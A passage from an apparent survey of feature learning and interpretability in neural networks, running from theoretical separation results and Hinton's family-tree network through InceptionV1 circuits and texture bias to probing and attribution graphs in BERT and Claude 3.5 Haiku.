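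Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that the advantage of learned features over fixed ones survives. The functions in his proof take *m* blocks of *m*² bits each, so *m* = 3 gives three blocks of nine bits. Each block has its own condition, such as "bit 2 is on and bit 5 is off", and the answer is yes if at least one block meets its condition. The learner knows where the blocks are but not the conditions. To represent all such functions, a single fixed list of features must grow exponentially with *m*.

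The network has a single hidden layer, with a separate group of ReLU units for each block. Training has two stages. The first takes one step on the hidden weights and uses only the sign of each slope, so a weight goes up by 1, goes down by 1 or stays the same. While computing the slopes, the algorithm adds random noise to each unit's bias, separately for each example. By chance, the noise leaves a few units on for only a handful of examples each, all of which meet the block's condition. For each of these units, the step adds 1 to the weight of every fact, such as "bit 7 is on", that is true in at least one of those examples.

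After this step, such a unit counts the facts about a new input that were true in none of the chosen examples. Its total input starts from a constant and falls by 1 for each such fact, apart from a small random contribution. If the condition is "bit 2 is on and bit 5 is off", all the chosen examples met it, so "bit 5 is on" was true in none of them. An input that breaks the condition therefore always lowers the total. An input that meets the condition may also lower it, if a fact irrelevant to the condition was true in none of the examples, so one unit isn't enough to decide whether an input meets the condition.

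The second stage freezes the hidden weights and trains only the output weights, which combine many counters with different thresholds. This is logistic regression on the features from the first stage, and its error is again shaped like a single bowl. Most of the proof shows that, for any distribution of inputs, the hidden layer is very likely to contain enough good counters.

"Efficient" here means efficient relative to using a fixed list of features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the training time grows exponentially with *m* to the power 2/3, whereas the number of fixed features grows exponentially with *m* itself. For *m* = 1,000, the exponents are 100 and 1,000. The training time is still far from polynomial in the number of bits, but no fixed list of features whose length is polynomial in the training time can represent the class.

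The set-up also favours the network. Its designer builds in the block structure, and the useful counters are so rare that the hidden layer must be enormous. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary training, without the added noise, could do as well. The result also doesn't make parity easier to learn. He notes that researchers strongly believe the usual networks and training methods can't efficiently learn parities over many bits.

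### Why useful inputs keep their weights

Following every training step is possible only in simplified problems like these. Another approach is to ask what must be true of the weights when training stops. One popular conjecture uses the *average gradient outer product*, a square table with one row and one column for each input. Each entry is the product of the slopes of the network's output with respect to two inputs, averaged over all examples. The diagonal entries give the network's average squared sensitivity to each input.

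For the parity *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with 50 inputs, the slope with respect to *x*₁ is *x*₂*x*₃, whose square is always 1, and the slope with respect to an irrelevant input is 0. The product of the slopes for two different inputs averages to zero. The 50 × 50 table of these averages therefore has three ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. According to the conjecture, the first layer's weights follow the same pattern (up to a power), so only the three inputs that affect the output have large weights.

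Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived a similar relation that is certain to hold in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. When training has settled, the pull on each weight must exactly balance the push from the data:

λ*w* = −(average slope of the error with respect to *w*)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If an input doesn't help to predict the label, its slopes average out to nothing and its weight decays to zero. The theorem applies this balance to a whole layer. If *W* is the layer's table of weights and *h*ᵢ its list of inputs for example *i*, then with *N* examples

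*W*ᵀ*W* = −(1 / *N*λ) · Σᵢ (slope of the error with respect to *h*ᵢ) · *h*ᵢᵀ

The proof is only a few lines long. In networks with five hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the two sides of the theorem's relation generally matched more closely than those of the older conjecture. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built artificial cases in which the conjecture fails almost completely while the theorem holds. But such a relation describes a network at the end of training, and it would hold equally for one that had learned poor features.

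The relation can also supply features to a method that otherwise has none. Boix-Adsera and colleagues fitted a kernel regression, used the theorem's table to rescale the inputs, and repeated this for five rounds. On parity with 50 inputs, of which up to four mattered, the table eventually singled out the relevant inputs. The hardest case took 50,000 examples. On 120 ordinary tabular datasets, the same rescaling raised average accuracy only from 83.7% to about 85%.

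### Feature learning without generalization

A network can change its features without improving them. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled labels, where there is no real pattern to learn. They measured the strength of feature learning by how much a network's kernel had changed from its starting point. For an image classifier, this measure did not distinguish between the two kinds of training.

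They also used staircase functions, which add up products of increasing length, such as *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. Here the kernel did move further with correct labels, once there were about 3,000 examples. But when the researchers rescaled the network's output by a constant, the difference disappeared while the error on new examples stayed about the same. A measure based on directions in the hidden layers was no more reliable. With 20,000 examples, it indicated more feature learning in the last hidden layer when the labels were shuffled, even though the test error was 6.4 with shuffled labels and 0.0000002 with correct ones.

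A network can thus reorganise its hidden layers to memorise noise. Göring and colleagues propose judging the quality of features separately, by how much better the trained network predicts new examples than its lazy version does, and this difference is very large on sparse parity.

The word "feature" also has several meanings in this literature. Among the definitions that Göring and colleagues collect, one group treats features as slopes with respect to the weights, another as mathematical components of the last hidden layer's kernel, and a third as directions in a layer. None of these definitions requires a feature to stand for anything a person would recognise.

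### Family trees

Hinton's family-tree network produced features that people did recognise. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, drew up two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each and exactly the same shape. He turned them into facts with three parts, such as "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". With 12 relationships, from father to niece, there were 104 such facts. The network received a person and a relationship and had to give the right person, or both people if there were two. (Colin has two aunts.)

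The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. Only one unit in each group was on at a time, so Colin's input pattern was no more like his sister Charlotte's than like that of the Italian Roberto. Hinton chose this encoding to remove any hint of which properties mattered.

The 24 person units fed into six hidden units, so the network had to describe each person with six numbers. The 12 relationship units fed into another six. Both groups fed into a layer of 12 units, then a layer of six, then an output layer with one unit per person. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and kept four back as a test. He did this twice, starting from different random weights. The network got all four test facts right the first time and three of the four the second.

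The network could not have produced that result by matching people directly to answers. In training, the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one, so the simple correlation between people and answers favored wrong answers. The network had to use something that its training facts had in common.

To find out what the six hidden units represented, Hinton looked at the weights to each one from the input units for the 24 people. One hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. A third encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to. Nobody had specified nationality, generation or branch, and no input unit stood for any of them, yet someone looking at the weights could quickly name all three.

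Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had very similar codes. Learning from one tree therefore carried over to the other. The same rule connecting generations could work for both families, while the nationality unit kept the answer in the right family.

None of the six units tracked whether the person was male or female, which is surprising in a network that learned about aunts and uncles. Hinton thought this was probably because every relationship on his list fixes the sex of the answer, which makes the sex of the person in the question redundant. One of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of the answer. He expected that including "spouse" in the list would have made it more useful for the network to represent the first person's sex too. The features thus depended on the questions in the training set as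 well as on the facts about the families.

Hinton suggested describing a unit by the set of people who turn it on, because saying that its activity means "old" raises awkward questions about whether the network understands the word. In the terms used earlier, listing the people describes the vehicle without making the further claim that its content is "old". He also compared the network's search to that of chemists, who had to group very different-looking substances into acids, salts and bases before they could state simple laws about them.

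Two runs and four test facts are weak evidence about neural networks in general, and Hinton did not test the units' names by changing a unit's activation and checking the answers. The names are still better supported than most, because each unit had only 24 possible people to respond to, and its 24 incoming weights and bias fully describe its behaviour. Hinton also added weight decay to make the weights easier to read. Rumelhart and colleagues note of the same network that, with weight decay, a weight's final size indicates how useful it is in reducing the error. Even with these advantages, the published accounts name the role of only three of the six units that describe people.

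## Image classifiers: from edges to objects with depth

Hinton could name units in his family-tree network because each one received its input directly from 24 units representing people whose relationships he knew. In a deep image classifier, most units receive their input from other learned units, several layers away from the pixels. Researchers often describe such a network as a hierarchy, with edge detectors in the early layers, part detectors in the middle and whole-object detectors near the end. Much evidence supports this description, but the idea that features become "more abstract with depth" combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

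### How layers combine simple detectors

Most of this research concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, to a patch of the image at every position. Suppose a filter covers 3 × 3 pixels, with weights of 1 in the top row, 0 in the middle row and −1 in the bottom row. If the top row of a patch has brightness 0.9 and the bottom row 0.1, the weighted sum is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4. On a patch of uniform brightness, the sum is 0. The filter detects horizontal edges that are brighter on top, and its outputs form a map of where those edges are. Researchers usually count the filter and its map as one unit.

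When the bright side is at the bottom, the sum is −2.4, which a ReLU turns into 0. Detecting both kinds of edge therefore takes two filters, one the negative of the other. If *s* is the first filter's sum, a unit in the next layer can add the two outputs:

ReLU(*s*) + ReLU(−*s*) = |*s*|

This unit responds to a horizontal edge whichever side is bright, which no single filter followed by a ReLU could do. Many networks also have pooling steps, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map, so an edge can often move a pixel or two with little effect on the output.

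Stacking layers also enlarges the area of the image that a unit depends on. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The network's input images are 224 pixels wide, and its first filters are 7 pixels wide. Given the sizes and spacing of the filters and pooling steps, a unit in layer 2 depends on a square 27 pixels wide, and units in layers 3, 4 and 5 depend on squares 75, 107 and 139 pixels wide.

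Several later units can also use the same earlier units. Wheels, eyes and coins all have curved outlines, so one set of curve detectors can contribute to detectors for all three. An analyst writing terms for a regression on pixels would have to build each object's detector from scratch.

### From edges to a car in InceptionV1

The most detailed account of such a hierarchy is of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which researchers at Google trained on ImageNet in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* to study its individual units and the weights between them. They call a set of features and the weights that connect them a *circuit*.

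A companion article, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), sorts the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families. Most first-layer units detect either contrasts of colour or edges at a particular angle. The edge detectors, called Gabor filters, mostly come in pairs that are negatives of each other, and units in the second layer combine the pairs much as in the formula above. In the third layer, about a quarter of the units detect lines, and a few detect tiny curves made of short edge segments. Units in the fourth and fifth layers detect larger curves, circles and the boundaries of objects. The layer where a feature appears can vary between networks. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes a network in which Gabor filters appeared only in the third layer.

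The weights from a small, early curve detector to a larger, later one form a 5 × 5 grid, because the later unit takes input from the earlier one at 25 positions. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, so the later unit responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. The weights along that arc are negative if the early detector has the opposite orientation. The pattern of weights rotates from one curve detector to the next as the orientation of the curve changes.

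Further on, in a layer called mixed4c, is a unit that detects cars. Olah and colleagues found that its main inputs come from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in the layer before. Windows raise its activation when they are in the upper part of its area and lower it when they are in the bottom part. For wheels it is the other way round. A simplified version with made-up weights would be

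*z* = (windows above) + (car body) + (wheels below) − (windows below) − (wheels above) − 1

where each item is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the unit's activation is ReLU(*z*). An ordinary car gives *z* = 2. An office building with windows above and below gives −1, so the unit stays off. An upside-down car gives −2, even though it has all the right parts.

The published circuits show edges forming curves, curves forming circles, and wheels contributing to cars, but not how the network gets from circles to wheels. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that one could trace each detector back to the input, though it would take a lot of work.

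The evidence is strongest for the curve detectors. Their activations rise and fall as expected when researchers present artificial curves of different angles and sizes, and as an image rotates, one detector switches off while the next switches on. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used what they had learned from the trained network to set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand. Its responses approximated those of the learned units across a range of radii and orientations. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) reports that the network misclassified animals facing right after the removal of a higher-level unit, a detector for right-facing heads and necks.

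Image classifiers learn some features that few analysts would have thought to write as terms. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. This pattern often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background, and units in later layers use it to detect boundaries. Other units have no single description; one responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

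### Four meanings of "more abstract"

The car detector is more abstract than an edge detector because it responds to a larger part of the image, ignores irrelevant variation such as the car's colour, and matches a category that people have a word for. Researchers also sometimes call a whole layer more abstract because a linear probe can separate the classes more easily from its activations.

These properties don't have to occur together. A unit that computed the average brightness of a photograph would respond to the whole image without distinguishing any kind of object. A detector for the colour red has a simple name but needs only one pixel. A probe could separate dogs from cars by combining many units, none of which responds only to dogs.

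### Size and tolerance

Zeiler and Fergus mainly tested size and tolerance. To see what activated a unit, they set all the other activations in its layer to zero and ran the network's steps in reverse, from that layer back to the pixels. Pooling discards the position of the largest value, so they recorded those positions when running the network forward and used them when running it in reverse. The resulting image shows the parts of the photograph that produced the activation. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each randomly selected unit.

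The layer 2 images contained corners and combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 images contained textures, such as mesh, and printed text. Layer 4 images showed dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 images showed keyboards and whole dogs in various poses. The photographs that activated one layer-5 unit seemed to have nothing in common until the method showed that the unit responded to grass in the background.

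Part of this progression follows from the network's architecture. A unit that depends on a square 27 pixels wide can't detect a large keyboard, whatever it learns. Units in layer 5 depend on a larger area, but that doesn't explain why they detected keyboards and dogs rather than large, elaborate textures, so training must have contributed too.

Zeiler and Fergus shifted, resized and rotated five photographs by varying amounts to see how the network responded. Small changes greatly altered the activations in layer 1 but had a much weaker effect in layer 7. The network's output was stable when an object moved or changed size, but generally not when it rotated, unless the object was symmetrical.

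A circuit in InceptionV1 shows one way for a network to become tolerant of the direction a dog's head faces. Over three layers, separate sets of units detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Units in the next layer then respond to both. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this solution, since a network could also recognise dogs from any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. According to *Curve Detectors*, the curve detectors are tolerant in another way, responding much the same whatever the curve's brightness, texture and colour.

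### Units that match a named category

The images that Zeiler and Fergus produced still needed a person to say what they showed. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step with 63,305 images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image areas with the top 0.5% of its activations and compared these with the areas labelled for each concept:

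match = (area in both) / (area in either)

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the match score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low enough that a unit could pass even if most of the area it highlighted was unrelated to the concept.

In AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, while the fifth had many more object and part detectors. Bau and colleagues also had human raters check the automatic labels for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The raters judged whether a phrase described most of the patches that strongly activated a unit. The table shows how many units had a human-written description that the raters accepted and, among those units, how often they accepted the automatic label.

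| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% |

Units in later layers were easier to name overall, although those in layer 2 were harder to name than those in layer 1. About a quarter of the units in the last of these layers still had no agreed description.

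Bau and colleagues then replaced the 256 units of layer 5 with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures contained the same information, so a linear probe could separate the classes just as well, but they detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. The individual units are therefore special in some way, and a layer can make classes easy to separate without having units that people could name.

A name can also overstate how well a unit detects something. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) tested how well units, alone and in combination, detected labelled parts of objects. Some combinations covered wheels, wings and heads well but also responded to other things, so the study calls them weak part detectors. Small parts such as eyes, tails and headlights mostly had no good detector. Names can omit differences between similar units, too. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*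 (2018) gives the example of several InceptionV1 units that all detect floppy ears but seem to differ in the length and droopiness they respond to.

Olah and colleagues define a feature as any function that gives one number for each input, and a *meaningful* feature as one that responds to a property people can put into words. In a later talk, Olah said he didn't want the definition to depend on humans. He thought of a feature as a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but admitted he didn't know how to define that properly.

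### Separability and transfer

Alain and Bengio measured separability by training linear probes on successive blocks of ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, to predict the image's category. The probes' error fell from 99% on the input pixels to 31% after the last block, with hardly any reversals. Some improvement is unavoidable because the network ends in a linear classifier and training adjusts the last hidden layer to suit it, but the training objective doesn't require the improvement to be so steady. Their experiment with random weights showed that probe scores can also improve with depth in an untrained network.

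Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, asked how closely each layer depends on the categories in its training data. This comes closest to asking whether a feature matches a category, but it doesn't require anyone to name what a unit detects. They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two sets of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first *n* layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify the other set.

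Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly when Yosinski and colleagues also froze layer 3, and more clearly from layer 4 onwards. Features specific to the old categories explain only part of this loss. In a control, the researchers froze the first layers of a network and retrained the rest on the *same* categories. Accuracy fell here too, most noticeably around layers 4 and 5, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and retraining did not recover the fit. The control network's accuracy had largely recovered by layers 6 and 7, so most of the transferred network's loss at those layers came from features specific to the original categories.

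Accuracy fell more when one set contained natural things and the other man-made ones. Late features still helped with new categories. When the researchers let the copied layers keep training, the networks were about 1.6 percentage points more accurate on average than those trained from scratch.

### Buckner on transformational abstraction

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2018), in *Empiricism without Magic*, connects these networks with an old dispute about general ideas. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be of a triangle that is neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley replied that nobody can form such an idea. He and David Hume held that people think of a particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. Their view leaves the problem of how the mind chooses which differences between triangles to ignore.

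Buckner's answer is *transformational abstraction*. A convolutional network transforms an image repeatedly, and each step makes the representation more tolerant of "nuisance variation", such as changes in position, size and pose. Filters combine simpler features into more complex ones, and pooling makes the result less sensitive to exactly where those features are. After enough steps, very different pictures of triangles produce similar activations, which differ from those produced by pictures of squares. The network's general idea of a triangle, so far as it has one, lies in the series of transformations that brings the examples together, so it doesn't need a picture of a triangle in general.

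Of the four meanings, this account best fits tolerance and separability. It doesn't require any single unit to stand for triangles, so Bau and colleagues' random mixtures don't contradict it. It is an account of perceptual categories, and recognising triangles is different from being able to prove something about them. The account also doesn't guarantee that a network will ignore the same variation as a person. That depends on training, and the next experiment found a large difference.

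### Texture instead of shape

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to several ImageNet classifiers. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 31% for GoogLeNet (the same design as InceptionV1).

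This is a serious objection to the simplest version of the hierarchy, in which the late layers assemble parts into an object and the network's answer depends on that object. A unit that people would call an elephant detector may respond mostly to wrinkled grey skin. It would pass many tests of tolerance, because the skin looks similar in any pose, and it would help a probe separate the classes.

The objection has limits. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of different paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the category. This network's answer matched the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore comes more from the training images than from convolution itself. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) also reports that the hidden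 layers contain more information about shape than the networks' answers reflect. This is consistent with the curve detectors that researchers found in InceptionV1, which mostly classifies by texture.

More recent networks rely on texture much less. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported that its largest model chose shape over texture 87% of the time. People can see both shape and texture, but adversarial examples show that networks can also rely on patterns people don't notice.

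### Whether to trust feature visualizations

Much of the evidence for named units comes from *feature visualization*, which generates an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. If *h*(*x*) is the unit's activation for image *x*, the method looks for

*x*\* = the image *x* that maximises *h*(*x*)

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases *h*, much as training adjusts weights. On its own, this tends to produce something like static. Rational Animations, a video channel, explains in a script on InceptionV1 that researchers get recognisable images by shifting, rotating and resizing the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. The recognisable images therefore depend partly on the researchers' choices.

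*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2024) showed that a unit's visualization can misrepresent how the unit responds to natural photographs. The researchers gave a network a small circuit that distinguished photographs from the synthetic images that arise during visualization. The unit behaved as before on photographs, but the circuit switched it to a different function on synthetic images, so the researchers could make the visualization show any picture they chose.

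The researchers found a related problem in InceptionV1, which nobody had tampered with in this way. Through most of the network, visualizations for a category produced activations quite unlike those of natural photographs from the same category. A visualization can thus activate a unit through a different path in the network than real images do. The researchers also proved that, without further assumptions about a network, we can infer very little from its maximum about its behaviour on other inputs.

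Zeiler and Fergus's method avoids part of this problem by starting from real photographs. However, they acknowledged that it shows one activation at a time and not the joint activity of a layer. *Striving for Simplicity* found that it failed to give sharp, recognisable images for the higher layers of a network without pooling. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, adds that the interpretations are subjective, since they usually rest on the judgement of the method's inventors.

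Olah answered a similar question by calling visualizations "just variable names". On this view, the picture of a car is a convenient label for unit 447 of mixed4c, and the unit is defined by its weights from the window, body and wheel units. This is a reasonable defence of the circuits work, where researchers also check real photographs and weights. But the weights explain the unit only if the labels on the earlier units are right, so researchers have to keep checking down to the pixels. They have come close to doing this for curves but are much further from it for cars.

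### Whether selective units matter

Even a well-named unit may contribute little to the network's answers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was:

selectivity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and *b* is its average activation for all the other classes. A unit active for only one class scores 1, and a unit equally active for every class scores 0. They then removed units from networks that classified handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet images, and measured how much accuracy fell. Removing a highly selective unit, such as a "cat neuron", generally reduced accuracy no more than removing an unselective one.

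Zeiler and Fergus had already found something similar. In one photograph of a car, the most strongly activated unit in layer 5 responded to text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel changed the classifier's output the most.

One reply is that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing the average. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes an experiment in which removing a single "snow" unit from a scene classifier cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. The network had 365 scene classes, so a loss of 10 points on one of them lowers the average by less than 0.03 points. The reply works less well for the small photographs that Morcos and colleagues used, which had only ten classes, because the same loss would lower the average by a full point.

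A network that generates images provides clearer evidence. According to Feucht and Bau, removing twenty units associated with trees eliminated more than half of the tree pixels from its pictures of churches. Activating "door" units added doors to buildings but not to the sky, so a unit's effect also depends on the rest of the network.

The disagreement continues. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model in which units with similar preferences lie close together, as they do in the brain. The researchers suppressed the 10% of units most selective for faces, and in other tests increased activity in regions selective for particular categories. They concluded that such regions are necessary and sufficient for the model to perceive a category. But the interventions changed many units at once, so the importance of any single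 unit remains unclear. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite other 2026 work that again found that selectivity poorly predicts importance. They recommend treating the single unit as a hypothesis about how a network is organised, and testing it against groups of units and directions.

### Vision transformers

Many image models are now vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and can combine information from any of them in every layer. The first layer can therefore depend on the whole image, unlike the first layer of a convolutional network. If a vision transformer's early features are still small and local, it can't be because its early layers only have access to nearby patches.

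*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined three vision transformers: one trained on labelled images, one trained to match images with captions (CLIP) and one trained on images alone (DINOv2). Because individual units in these models often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. The researchers described 200 of these directions per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all.

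Early layers mostly detected colours, lines and other patterns within a single patch. Later layers detected parts of objects and whole objects, including one direction for the foreheads of many animals. The second layer of the model trained on labels had curve detectors that together covered every angle, as in InceptionV1. So the progression from simple patterns to objects doesn't depend on convolution. Some details do depend on the design, such as a first-layer direction that responded to L-shaped corners only when they fell within a single patch.

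Kim and colleagues, along with 16 people from outside the field, rated a random mixture of directions and single units without knowing which was which. Both groups found the directions easier to interpret than the units in every layer, but they found the middle layers harder than the early or late ones. Some directions in the middle layers seemed to track the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. These properties are abstract by most standards and useful for understanding a picture, but raters found them hard to put into words.

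To test whether the directions affected the models' answers, Kim and colleagues traced circuits through the layers and replaced everything outside a circuit with typical values. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, circuits from the model trained on labels preserved 94% of its score for the correct category, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Circuits made of single units preserved 61%, and randomly chosen directions 30%. When they removed a circuit's directions from one layer, the activations of its directions in later layers fell by 55% on average, compared with 36% for random circuits. The later features therefore depend on the earlier ones, but the drop for random circuits shows that much of this dependence is spread across the whole network.

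## Language models: abstraction that rises and then falls with depth

An image classifier outputs a category such as "dog", so its last layers can ignore the dog's position and pose. A language model has to output a particular next word, in the right language. If its middle layers represent something as general as "the opposite of small", its later layers must still turn that into "large", "grand" or "大". The most abstract layers of a language model may therefore be in the middle.

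### How the layers add up

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a list of numbers for each one. In the models that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) analysed in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, every layer adds to that list:

*h*(after the layer) = *h*(before the layer) + *a* + *m*

Here *a* is the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and *m* is the output of a small network of hidden units that works on each token separately. Researchers call the running sum *h* the residual stream. After the last layer, a softmax regression predicts the next token from *h*. Whatever an early layer adds to *h* stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a property can still be read from *h* many layers after the one that computed it.

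### Grammar before meaning in BERT

The best-known early evidence about depth comes from BERT, a model from Google trained mainly to fill in missing words. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, probed it for eight kinds of linguistic information. They trained one probe on the starting lists of numbers, another that could also use layer 1, and so on up to all 24 layers. If Δ*ₗ* is the improvement in the probe's score from adding layer *l*, then

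expected layer = Σ *l* · Δ*ₗ* / Σ Δ*ₗ*

For example, if layers 1, 2 and 3 improved a score by 6, 2 and 2 points and later layers added nothing, the expected layer would be (6 + 4 + 6) / 10 = 1.6.

Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software handled these tasks in much the same order. The order held only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and switched to an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying Toronto as the target of "smoked".

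Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced these results in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* but disputed their interpretation. Some tasks involve words that are further apart, and for several tasks the expected layer rises with that distance. When they compared examples of similar length, grammatical links had a lower expected layer than labelling names at every length. But a dataset with long grammatical links and short names would reverse the order. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

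Seven tasks can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so the type of task still rules out most rankings. But a ranking from a single dataset partly reflects how far apart the words are, so it shouldn't be read as a scale of abstraction.

### From Dallas to Austin

Probes show what one can read from a layer, but not how one layer's results contribute to the next. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace those contributions in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state and then its capital.

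Most of the model's hidden units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for them, called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million units, only a few of which are active at a time. They call these units features, but *latents* is more neutral, since a unit may not correspond to a feature of the original model. They then calculated how much each active latent contributed to the others and to the answer, and grouped latents with related meanings by hand.

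In the resulting graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. The Texas latents, together with latents for "capital", activate latents that make "Austin" more likely as the next word. The graph also has a path from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas.

Because the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and Claude answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the latents for naming a capital led Claude to give answers that weren't capitals.

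In the most telling test, the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and noted which latents represented California. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this. Replacing Texas with somewhere that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention.

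Texas is no more abstract than Dallas or Austin. It is interesting because it appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the model must have computed it as an intermediate step. The example shows that a model can answer in two steps, but it is a single prompt, chosen because the method worked on it, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

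*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of a model that takes both images and text, adds some support. It used 40 questions that required identifying a country from its flag and then identifying that country's capital. Changing the model's representation of the country could redirect the final answer, and also changing its representation of the capital gave better control over the answer.

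### Latents shared across languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 latents they classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified graph for every language, so the three computations only partly overlap.

The researchers then changed one part of the task at a time. When they replaced the latents for "opposite" with latents for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the original prompt used. Replacing the latents for "small" with latents for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", also in the original prompt's language. Replacing the early latents that track the language of the text changed the language of the answer. The model thus represents the operation, the word and the language separately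 enough for researchers to change each on its own. However, the synonym test needed an unnaturally strong intervention, at six times the latents' normal activation.

To see whether such sharing is common, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics, along with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which latents were active in each layer. For each pair of languages they calculated

overlap = (latents active in both versions) / (latents active in either)

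Suppose 300 latents are active for an English paragraph, 300 are active for its French translation, and 100 are active for both. The overlap is then 100 out of 500 distinct latents, or 20%. The baseline is the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Latents at the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared much more across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. The middle layers therefore respond similarly to the same content in different languages, much as an image classifier responds similarly to the same object in different poses. The late layers then have to restore the differences between languages.

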